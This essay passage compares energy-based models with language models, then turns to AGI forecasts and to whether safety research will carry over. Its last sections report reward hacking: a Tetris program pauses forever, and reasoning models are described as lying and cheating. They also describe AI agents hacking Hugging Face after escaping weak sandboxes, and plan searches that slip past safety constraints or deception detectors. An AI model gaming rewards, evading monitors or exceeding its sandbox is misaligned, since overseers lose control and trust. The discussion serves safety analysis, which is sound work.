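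Suppose an answer consists of two moves through a maze, and higher scores are better. Turning left scores 1 and turning right scores 0. After a left turn, both possible second moves score 0. After a right turn, one scores 3 and the other 0. A model that considered only the first move would turn right 27% of the time. To look ahead, it needs a score that includes what can follow:

q = r + log Σ exp(q′)

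Here r is the move's own score, and the sum runs over the scores q′ of the possible next moves. Turning left gets 1 + log(1 + 1) = 1.69, and turning right gets 0 + log(e³ + 1) = 3.05. The model now turns right 80% of the time, exactly as often as a model that scores all four routes at once.

This formula, called the soft Bellman equation in reinforcement learning, turns an energy-based model of whole answers into a language model with identical probabilities. Converting a language model into an energy-based one with the reversed formula takes little computation, but computing q directly from whole-answer scores requires a sum over every possible answer. Ordinary next-token training avoids this sum. Blondel and colleagues prove that it has the same lowest possible loss as training a model of whole answers on the same data, as long as the networks can represent any function. They checked this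 with transformers small enough for a computer to calculate Z exactly, and the two loss curves stayed close throughout training.

Reinforcement learning (RL) brings the two kinds of model even closer, because its ideal result is an energy-based model over whole answers. Blondel and colleagues describe RL fine-tuning as copying that ideal into a model that can write one token at a time. Fine-tuning does the computation for the search during training, as Dai and Du point out, while a model that searches at run time has to search again for every question.

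### What remains different

Energy-based models therefore can't represent any distribution over answers that language models can't. But one kind may still be much easier to train.

In Sudoku, for example, the energy of a completed grid can be the number of broken rules, which takes a few lines of code to compute. To be correct, a language model's next-token scores for the first empty cell have to reflect which digit leads to a valid solution, so the network has to solve the puzzle before it writes anything. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this extra work. A language model can reduce it by reasoning in writing first, but their theory doesn't yet cover how much that helps.

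The guarantee for imperfect networks is also weak for long answers. If every score is within ε of its correct value, the divergence between the two models is at most 2Tε for answers of up to T tokens. With an error of 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, the limit is 2, so a typical answer's probability could be wrong by a factor of about seven.

LeCun's case has to rest on how well each kind of model trains and searches in practice, which is a matter for experiments.

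### Energy-Based Transformers

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, built a transformer that searches for each token:

1. It starts with a random guess at the probabilities of the next token.
2. The network reads the text so far together with the guess, and returns an energy.
3. Gradient descent changes the guess to lower the energy.
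4. After two or three such steps, the guess becomes the prediction.

Training uses the usual next-token error on the final guess, so the network learns to assign lower energy to guesses nearer the right token. The model still generates one token at a time, so it tests whether search improves each prediction but does not address LeCun's objection to generating text in sequence.

The main claim is that error falls up to 35% more steeply for energy-based models than for standard transformers as training grows. If tenfold more data cuts a standard transformer's error by 21%, a slope 35% steeper would cut it by 27%. An energy-based model can therefore start out worse than a standard transformer and still overtake it eventually.

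The energy-based model's advantage was largest when Gladstone and colleagues increased the amount of data, but slight when they increased total computation, which matters more for cost. Each refinement step takes a lot of computation because training has to differentiate through a gradient and the network processes a guess alongside every token of text. The researchers estimate that an ordinary transformer needs about 6 operations per parameter for each training token, while theirs needs about 20 per refinement step. Two steps therefore take about 40, or 6.7 times as many.

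According to *Transformers Energized*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the energy-based models needed about ten times as much computation as the language models to reach the same perplexity (a measure of prediction error, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between). Their perplexity improved about 3% faster with additional computation. If both models improve steadily with every tenfold increase in computation, a model that starts ten times behind and improves 3% faster catches up after a 10³⁴-fold increase, which is impossible. If it improved 20% faster, a millionfold increase would be enough. The forecast depends almost entirely on a small difference in how fast the models improve, which is hard to measure on models with at most 800 million parameters.

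The energy-based model's results at run time look better. Taking more steps and choosing the lowest-energy guess from several improved its perplexity on unfamiliar text by up to 29%. The standard transformer gained nothing from extra computation, but models this small don't benefit from written reasoning, so it had no good way to use the extra computation. Large language models do benefit from written reasoning, so the energy-based model's advantage might shrink or disappear at their size.

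There is also weak evidence that energy-based models generalise better. One had a slightly worse perplexity than the model it was compared with on the pretraining text (33.4 against 31.4, where lower is better), but did better on three of four other datasets. On school mathematics problems, for example, its perplexity was 43.3 against 49.6.

In energy-based models with little training, picking the best of ten guesses sometimes gave worse results than picking the best of two, because more guesses gave the search more chances to find a bad one that the network wrongly gave a low energy. This became less common with more training data. When generating pictures from captions, the models often produced blurred images. Hundreds of different photographs could fit the same caption, and training had merged these good answers into one low-energy region around their average. Using an energy function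 is therefore not enough to prevent the kind of blur that LeCun criticises in pixel prediction.

In the blog post *Energy-Based Transformers*, Rudraraju (2026) noted that no independent laboratory had published a replication after ten months. Another group has since built a related model and tested it more widely on language.

### OpenEBFM

In October 2026, Pu, Lu and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released OpenEBFM, a family of energy-based language models with 268 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Each model starts with a random latent state, takes one gradient step to lower the state's energy, and then predicts the next token from the updated state and the text. The team trained the models on up to 10 billion tokens and tested them on 19 question-answering tasks and seven text-prediction tasks.

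The table gives average accuracy on the 19 question-answering tests, compared with GPT-style models of the same depth:

| Training text | Smallest GPT | Smallest OpenEBFM | Largest GPT | Largest OpenEBFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClimbMix | 33.8% | 35.1% | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| DCLM | 36.1% | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| FineWeb | 36.3% | 35.9% | 39.5% | 43.9% |

The lead was more than four points in all three large comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck, and it grows with model size. The lead was much smaller in predicting unfamiliar text, with an average error of 1.35 bits per byte against 1.37.

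However, these comparisons give both models the same number of tokens, and OpenEBFM does much more computation per token. According to the estimate for Energy-Based Transformers, a single refinement step makes training take at least three times as much computation. Pu and colleagues plot results at fixed amounts of computation only for their own models, not for GPT.

The data savings they report don't make up for the extra computation per token. On ClimbMix, they report that OpenEBFM models of three sizes needed 4.5, 3.5 and 5.1 billion tokens to match GPTs trained on 7 billion. They also report savings of between 0.67 and 2.24 billion tokens, which doesn't fit those numbers. Even in the best case, training on half the tokens with three times the computation per token takes 50% more computation overall. With the same amount of computation, a GPT could have trained on far more text.

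The large GPTs may also have been weak baselines. On ClimbMix, the largest scored slightly below the middle-sized one, which suggests that it was trained on too little data or with poor settings. The rule of thumb from DeepMind's Chinchilla work is about 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 20 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters.

The best argument for OpenEBFM is that good text may run out before computing power does. Developers would then be willing to use three times as much computation to train a model that learns more from each token. But they could also use that computation to train a larger GPT or train one on the same text several times, so a fair test would compare OpenEBFM with GPTs trained in those ways.

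It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the energy function. Training rewards only correct next-token predictions and does not require good answers to have low energy. The single gradient step may help mainly by adding computation, as extra layers would. Researchers could test this by giving a GPT a second pass through its own layers, with the same amount of compute but no energy function.

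### Solving Sudoku by lowering an energy

The most impressive results from energy-based models so far are on puzzles. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with only 1.8 million parameters that solves very hard Sudokus. The network represents each cell of the grid as a list of numbers, initially random. Gradient descent with a little noise changes these numbers to lower a learned energy, and a simple formula converts the result into digits. The search stops when the energy is almost flat. The network can also make several attempts and keep the one with the lowest energy.

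The researchers trained it on 1,000 puzzles, each in 1,000 equivalent versions, in about three hours on one graphics processor. They then tested it on 422,786 new puzzles, counting an answer as right only if all 81 cells were correct. Its rivals in the table are also small networks that repeatedly update an internal state, but without an energy function:

| Model | Parameters | One attempt | Several attempts |
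|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 5–7 million | 87.4% | – |
| EqR | 5–7 million | 93.0% | 99.8% (128 attempts) |
| Looped Flows | 5–7 million | 97.9% | 99.3% (5 attempts) |
| Energy-Based Reasoner | 1.8 million | 99.4% | 99.9% (5 attempts) |

Chen and colleagues report that their model used up to 345 times less computation at run time than the next-best model. That figure compares it with EqR making 128 long attempts at each puzzle, which takes an extreme amount of computation to gain the last few points of accuracy. The gap is smaller with other models. A single attempt by the energy-based model takes less than a fifth of the computation of one by GRAM, another small network, which solved 86.6% of the puzzles. That is still a large improvement, especially as the energy-based model is much more accurate.

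The energy matters in this design. Replacing gradient descent with an update learned directly by the network reduced single-attempt accuracy from 99% to 60%. But accuracy also fell, to 45%, when the energy was kept and a part of the training that discourages the search from settling on wrong answers was removed. TRM gets 87% without the energy or that part of the training, so the success comes from a combination of techniques.

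The model had almost no advantage on mazes, where it found the required path in one attempt 87.4% of the time, against 87.0% for its closest rival. An early version of the energy function gave longer detours a lower energy, because each cell on the path could subtract from the total. The researchers had to change the formula so that no cell could lower the total. People who design or train an energy function can easily reward the wrong thing, as they can in reinforcement learning.

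Chen and colleagues trained a separate network for each type of puzzle, so the Sudoku network can't solve a maze or follow a written instruction. A language model that can run code can write a conventional Sudoku solver, which tries digits and backtracks until everything fits. The experiment does show that a tiny network can learn an efficient search from few examples. That is valuable, but Sudoku is an unusually favourable case because every answer has the same size and must obey the same few rules, neither of which is true of business plans.

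Logical Intelligence, a company that LeCun advises, also used Sudoku to introduce its energy-based model Kona in January 2026. It reported that Kona solved hard puzzles much faster than leading language models. However, it had barred the language models from writing code, which would have been the sensible way for them to solve the puzzles. The demonstration is evidence that Kona searches quickly when the rules are exact, but it doesn't show whether Kona can handle problems whose rules nobody has written down.

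### When low energy doesn't mean a good answer

An energy-based model works well only if its energy function is good. *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) describes a system whose energy function was bad. The system turned each problem into a representation, used gradient descent to lower the energy of a series of latent states, and decoded the last state into an answer.

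On logic problems, the system scored about 95% when it decoded its first representation without searching, but only about 56% after the search. The energy fell steadily during the search, as intended, but the answers didn't improve. On arithmetic, the correlation between the final energy and the size of the error was 0.073. Energy therefore accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in error and was almost useless for choosing between answers.

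Johansson attributes the logic result mainly to a mismatch in training. The decoder had learned to read only the initial representations, but the search moved the states into regions its training had not covered. The energy function had also received no information about whether the decoded answers were right.

This doesn't show that energy-based reasoning must fail, because the networks were tiny and every method did badly on arithmetic, including one with no energy function. Chen and colleagues avoided the same mistake by grading the answers decoded from states that the search visits. In their Sudoku tests, picking the attempt with the lowest energy worked almost as well as picking by checking against the known solution. But a developer needs correct answers to verify this. For a legal strategy or a business plan, a steadily falling energy might look like progress while the answer stayed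 the same or got worse. Energy-based models therefore share the current approach's weakness on tasks that are hard to check.

### Adding energy functions to language models

Some researchers keep the language model but borrow ideas from energy-based models. In *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently*, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025) use one model to produce latent "thoughts" about a question, adjust them in a few steps to lower their energy, and pass them to a frozen language model that writes the reasoning and the answer. They report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did about as well on school mathematics with one chain of reasoning as it normally does with ten combined.

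Another method changes the training instead. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) have a language model write whole passages, then train it so that the passages' statistical features match those of good examples. Their method matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards without needing a checker, and also improved perplexity. If these results hold for larger models and for tasks with no clear right answer, they could strengthen the case for current methods where it is weakest.

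Both methods build on a pretrained network, so they count as ordinary improvements if the test is whether engineers can keep that network. Energy functions could become common in AI without replacing language models. That would partly support LeCun's view of reasoning but count against his view that language models are a dead end.

### Why small gains often fade

The largest OpenEBFM run used a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a leading model. Training a model with 1.03 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, at 6 operations per parameter for each token, or about 2 × 10²⁰ if refinement triples the computation. Training Chinchilla in 2022 took about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly 3,000 times the higher estimate, and the leading models of 2026 have used far more.

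Many improvements that look good in small experiments disappear in larger ones. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google retested many published changes to the transformer under the same conditions and found that most made no meaningful difference. The following year, Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures and found that the best one could change with model size.

A new method's advantage in small models may not hold in larger ones. Inventors usually tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with. A new design may also supply something that a larger model would learn anyway. For example, a built-in way to reconsider a guess helps a small transformer that can't reason in writing, but a large one may already have learned to check its work. Small errors also matter more when researchers extend a trend far beyond their data, as the forecasts for Energy-Based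 Transformers illustrate.

Some improvements found in small models last as models grow. The transformer started in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and it kept its lead in larger models because it could process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors. Mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, also kept their advantage at large sizes. A more recent example is Muon, an improved form of gradient descent that became known through contests to train small language models quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of it to train a model with a trillion parameters, and both OpenEBFM and the Energy-Based Reasoners use Muon. These methods all get more out of each unit of computation on the available hardware.

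Energy-based models, by contrast, are currently hard to scale. Pu and colleagues say that standard software for splitting a large model across many graphics processors doesn't readily support the second derivatives that their training needs. Each processor therefore has to hold the whole model, so the model must fit in one processor's memory. Chen and colleagues had to write special code even for their much smaller networks. Engineers can probably solve these problems, but they have little reason to try until someone shows that energy-based models have an advantage when given the same amount of computation.

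A convincing test would train energy-based models and ordinary language models with the same computing budgets, ranging from about 10²⁰ to 10²³ operations. Both would get equally careful tuning and could use the same amount of computation at run time, including any used for written reasoning. If the energy-based models performed better, by a growing margin, across the upper part of that range, language-model companies would have a strong reason to change their methods.

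## What the answer changes for forecasts and for safety

Nobody has run a comparison large enough to show whether a new architecture would beat the current approach. Forecasters and safety researchers have to make decisions without that evidence, so it helps to know how much their work depends on the answer.

### A forecast with two cases

The chance of general intelligence by a given year is a sum over two cases:

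P = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the chance that current methods, with ordinary improvements, are enough. If they are, a is the chance that someone builds general intelligence by that year. If they aren't, b is the chance that someone finds the missing idea and makes it work by that year.

The table applies the formula to the year 2032, with invented numbers:

| Forecaster | s | a | b | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
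| Believer in current methods | 90% | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| Undecided | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Doubter | 10% | 80% | 20% | 26% |
| Doubter who expects a new idea soon | 10% | 80% | 60% | 62% |

In the first three rows, each 10-point increase in s raises the forecast by 6 points, because a and b are 60 points apart. If a and b were equal, changing s wouldn't change the forecast. For the doubters, b has nine times as much weight as a, so the forecast of anyone who agrees with LeCun about architecture depends mainly on how long a replacement would take.

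The dispute also matters less for distant dates. If a is 95% and b is 80% for 2060, the believer's forecast is about 94% and the doubter's is about 82%.

### How soon a new idea might come

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the wait in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In a version that fits his figures, the chance that the wait ends within x years is

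x / (t + x)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important idea is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 6/15, or 40%, by the end of 2032. If developers then needed two years to make the idea work, b would be 4/13, or 31%, and the first doubter's forecast would rise from 26% to 36%. Alexander expects the delay to be short, because laboratories already have the chips to scale up a new design quickly.

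A single interval is a weak basis for a forecast. The next big idea may also not be the one general intelligence requires. If two independent ideas were necessary, the chance of having both by the end of 2032 would be 0.4², or 16%. But if JEPA is already the right idea, only development time remains.

Alexander also argues that when scaling stops working, laboratories will immediately try the alternatives they already have, and progress will resume. That will happen only if one of those alternatives is good enough, and no one has yet shown that any energy-based language model is.

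Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, though he says he could be wrong. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that a different kind of AI will reach it in "probably 5–25 years". His main evidence that a better learning algorithm exists is the human brain, which learned to do science and build rockets with a design simple enough to fit in the genome. The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm is possible, but it gives little indication of when anyone will find it. Byrnes acknowledges that researchers have been trying to work out the brain's algorithm for decades.

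### What forecasters expect

The best-known survey on whether current methods are enough is by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people surveyed, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. According to a summary by van der Weij, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

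The question was about scaling current approaches, though people often cite the result as a vote against language models. Someone who expects scaling plus ordinary improvements to succeed could also have answered "unlikely", and "current approaches" is broad enough to include networks like LeCun's. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may not represent the whole sample. The survey also predates the mathematical proofs and ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026. It accompanied a panel that, according to The Decoder, worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025.

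*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a more recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a panel's forecasts from April and May of when AGI will arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, said 2047.

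Multiplying the experts' median estimates gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The question didn't specify how developers would build AGI, so these numbers cover both current methods and new ones. They also leave out physical work, so a lack of capable robots wouldn't delay the date.

The panel's views changed only modestly in nine months. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

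The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has changed its mind much faster. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts hardly changed in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather use it without human researchers than use the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

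None of the update's methods treats a missing idea as a separate case. They extend recent trends, or model how automated research would speed those trends up. Lindy's Law gives about a 10% chance of a major new idea in the next year. With that figure in the two-case formula, a 50% forecast for 2028 would require s, the probability that current methods are sufficient, to be at least 44%, even if sufficient methods were certain to succeed before then. Someone who puts s at 10% can accept the forecast only if they believe that AI will find the missing idea almost immediately.

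The gap between 2050 and 2027 comes partly from evidence that the institute's panel didn't have. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of a November report by METR on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Some doubters also changed their minds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel, who had pressed Amodei on why models can't learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

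### Could current systems find the missing idea?

If AI can do AI research, LeCun could be right that a new architecture is needed and still be wrong about the timing. Suppose human researchers would need 15 years to find the missing idea without AI's help. At twice that pace, they would need seven and a half years. If research started at twice that pace and then doubled in speed every year, they would need about 2.6 years.

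A METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October studying how fast research was going. It reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a speed-up factor of about 1.7 from AI alone. Three months earlier, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with their most aggressive model.

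Lorica notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

It is still much better evidence than staff opinion. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. Time savings can also mislead, because a researcher who uses AI to do ten quick analyses that weren't worth doing before has worked faster without producing much of value. METR (2026) tried to address this problem in its own survey by asking about speed and value separately.

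Computing power for experiments may limit further acceleration. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four for thinking and programming and six for training runs. If AI does the thinking and programming a hundred times faster, the project still takes 6.04 weeks, so it is only 1.66 times faster overall. Making overall progress 1.7 times faster is therefore a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times more productive.

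Better judgement can partly overcome this limit. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, a researcher who raises that to one in ten needs half as much computing time for each improvement. Lifland and colleagues call this ability "research taste". In the median run of their model that fits METR's figures, AI matched a typical human researcher in September 2026, but that is an assumption needed to fit the data, not a measurement. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

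A bigger gap in the evidence is that METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, and most of that progress probably came from improving methods Anthropic already uses. Finding a new architecture may require a different kind of judgement. Small designs can be tested quickly. If a model the size of LeWorldModel takes three hours to train on one graphics processor, a cluster of 100,000 processors could try 10,000 variants in under 20 minutes. But many designs that do best in small tests lose their advantage in large ones, and an AI researcher would have to predict which ones will keep it or use a lot of computing power to find out.

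Byrnes expected language models to be no more than a useful tool in this search, like a search engine or a programming library. He used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, more than a year after Byrnes wrote this, so his example now suggests that language models can help find such ideas. However, a proof checker can confirm a proof exactly, and no program can similarly certify that a small network will become generally intelligent when scaled up.

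### Whether today's safety research will carry over

Most research on AI safety uses today's models. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human judgements, made the case for this in a 2016 essay on "prosaic" AI alignment. He argued that developers might build general intelligence without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. In that case, safety researchers could test their ideas on existing systems, and he thought they should do so because there might be little time to start once general intelligence was close.

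How much of this work would survive a change of paradigm depends on what each method relies on:

| Safety method | What it relies on today | What a successor might change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's reasoning | The model does much of its reasoning in words | A planner could search through lists of numbers |
| Testing before release | The parameters then stay fixed | The system could keep learning |
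| Fine-tuning on human judgements | Pretraining has already taught the model to act like a person | The system could learn how to act from rewards alone |
| Monitoring large data centres | Training needs enormous computing power | Training could need very little |

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that a successor that works like a brain would be far more dangerous than a language model. He thinks today's models are mostly benign because they get nearly all their ability from imitating people, and so pick up ordinary human decency along with human skills. In his made-up example, a model's chance of writing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after reinforcement learning. Pretraining therefore supplies 47 of the about 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance increases.

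The system Byrnes expects would learn from rewards instead, using a world model and a critic. He imagines it watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. It would learn that queueing gets Ahmed ice cream, but it wouldn't learn to want to queue, or to care whether Ahmed gets any. Its programmers would have to write a reward function that made it care, and Byrnes says nobody knows how. Simple rewards often go wrong. One program learned to pause Tetris forever so it could never lose. Rewarding whatever human supervisors approve of may only teach a system to avoid getting caught doing things they disapprove of.

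A system that keeps learning would also be hard to supervise. If it had spent six months building a company, a supervisor would have to learn most of what it knew to check even one decision in a thousand.

Much of this case depends on the successor not imitating people, but a new paradigm could still use imitation. Developers could train a new architecture on human behaviour as well as rewards, and they would have a commercial reason to, because imitation is a cheap way to give it skills. LeCun expects to keep a language model as an interface. Sutton's OaK is closer to what Byrnes fears, since it learns continually from reward.

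Byrnes's argument also applies to language models as they get more of their ability from reinforcement learning. He says this training selects for success by any means, and that users already report more lying and cheating from reasoning models. The experiments in which reinforcement learning built new procedures in small models therefore support the view that current methods are enough, but they also weaken the hope that imitation will keep those methods safe.

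Christiano is now alarmed too. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano predicted in November 2026 that progress would be very rapid and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause until safety and security are much better. The bet on today's models could therefore fail even without a new paradigm, if the models' abilities improve faster than the safety research.

A pause would also be harder to enforce under the new paradigm that Byrnes expects. He guesses that a human-level system could be trained on one gaming graphics card, so tens of thousands of groups could train one. That would be very different from experience so far, but if he is even roughly right, monitoring data centres would do little to enforce a pause.

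### LeCun's built-in constraints

LeCun draws the opposite conclusion about safety from a design with many of the same parts. He argues that a system built to minimise a cost under fixed constraints would be controllable, because it would reject any plan that broke them. Its planner would choose actions that

minimise C(ŝ), subject to g(ŝ) ≤ 0

where ŝ is the series of states the world model predicts, C is the cost, and g is positive if a plan breaks a safety rule. For a kitchen robot, one rule might be that its arm never moves faster than half a metre per second when a person is within a metre. Fine-tuning a language model gives no such guarantee, since it makes bad behaviour less likely without ruling it out.

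With this design, engineers can read the rule, test it, and lower the speed limit without retraining the network. The design should work well for AMI's industrial examples, such as a jet engine, where sensors measure the relevant temperatures and pressures.

However, the rule applies to the states the world model predicts, which may differ from what happens. If the model fails to detect a nearby person once in 10,000 plans, a robot that makes 1,000 plans a day will make this error about every ten days. Today's small world models are much less reliable than that when conditions change, as LeWorldModel's failures showed when the background colour changed.

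Searching for the best-scoring plan makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose a planner evaluates 9,000 plans, of which 1,000 break the speed rule, and the world model wrongly predicts that 1% of those are safe. Ten unsafe plans pass the check. Speeding saves time, so one of the ten may well score best, in which case the planner will choose it. The critic in LeCun's design can cause the same problem because it is a trained network that may score unfamiliar plans wrongly. Correcting the critic afterwards cannot undo an irreversible action.

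Many important rules are also hard to express in a form a machine can check. No sensor measures whether an assistant has deceived a customer, for example. Engineers could train a network to detect deception and use its output as the constraint, but a powerful search might find plans that deceive the customer and that the detector misses.

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents went out of control. In one, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain agents. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the attack. But if the agents were doing as they were asked, the incident also shows how easily people can give a system an objective without ruling out harmful ways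 of achieving it. A planner that minimises a fixed cost would have the same problem.

Byrnes does agree with LeCun that engineers would have an advantage over evolution because they could choose a system's basic drives directly. He thinks the human brain's drives for compassion and following norms might amount to only dozens or hundreds of lines of code. LeCun's cost module would be a natural place for that code, but nobody yet knows how to write it.
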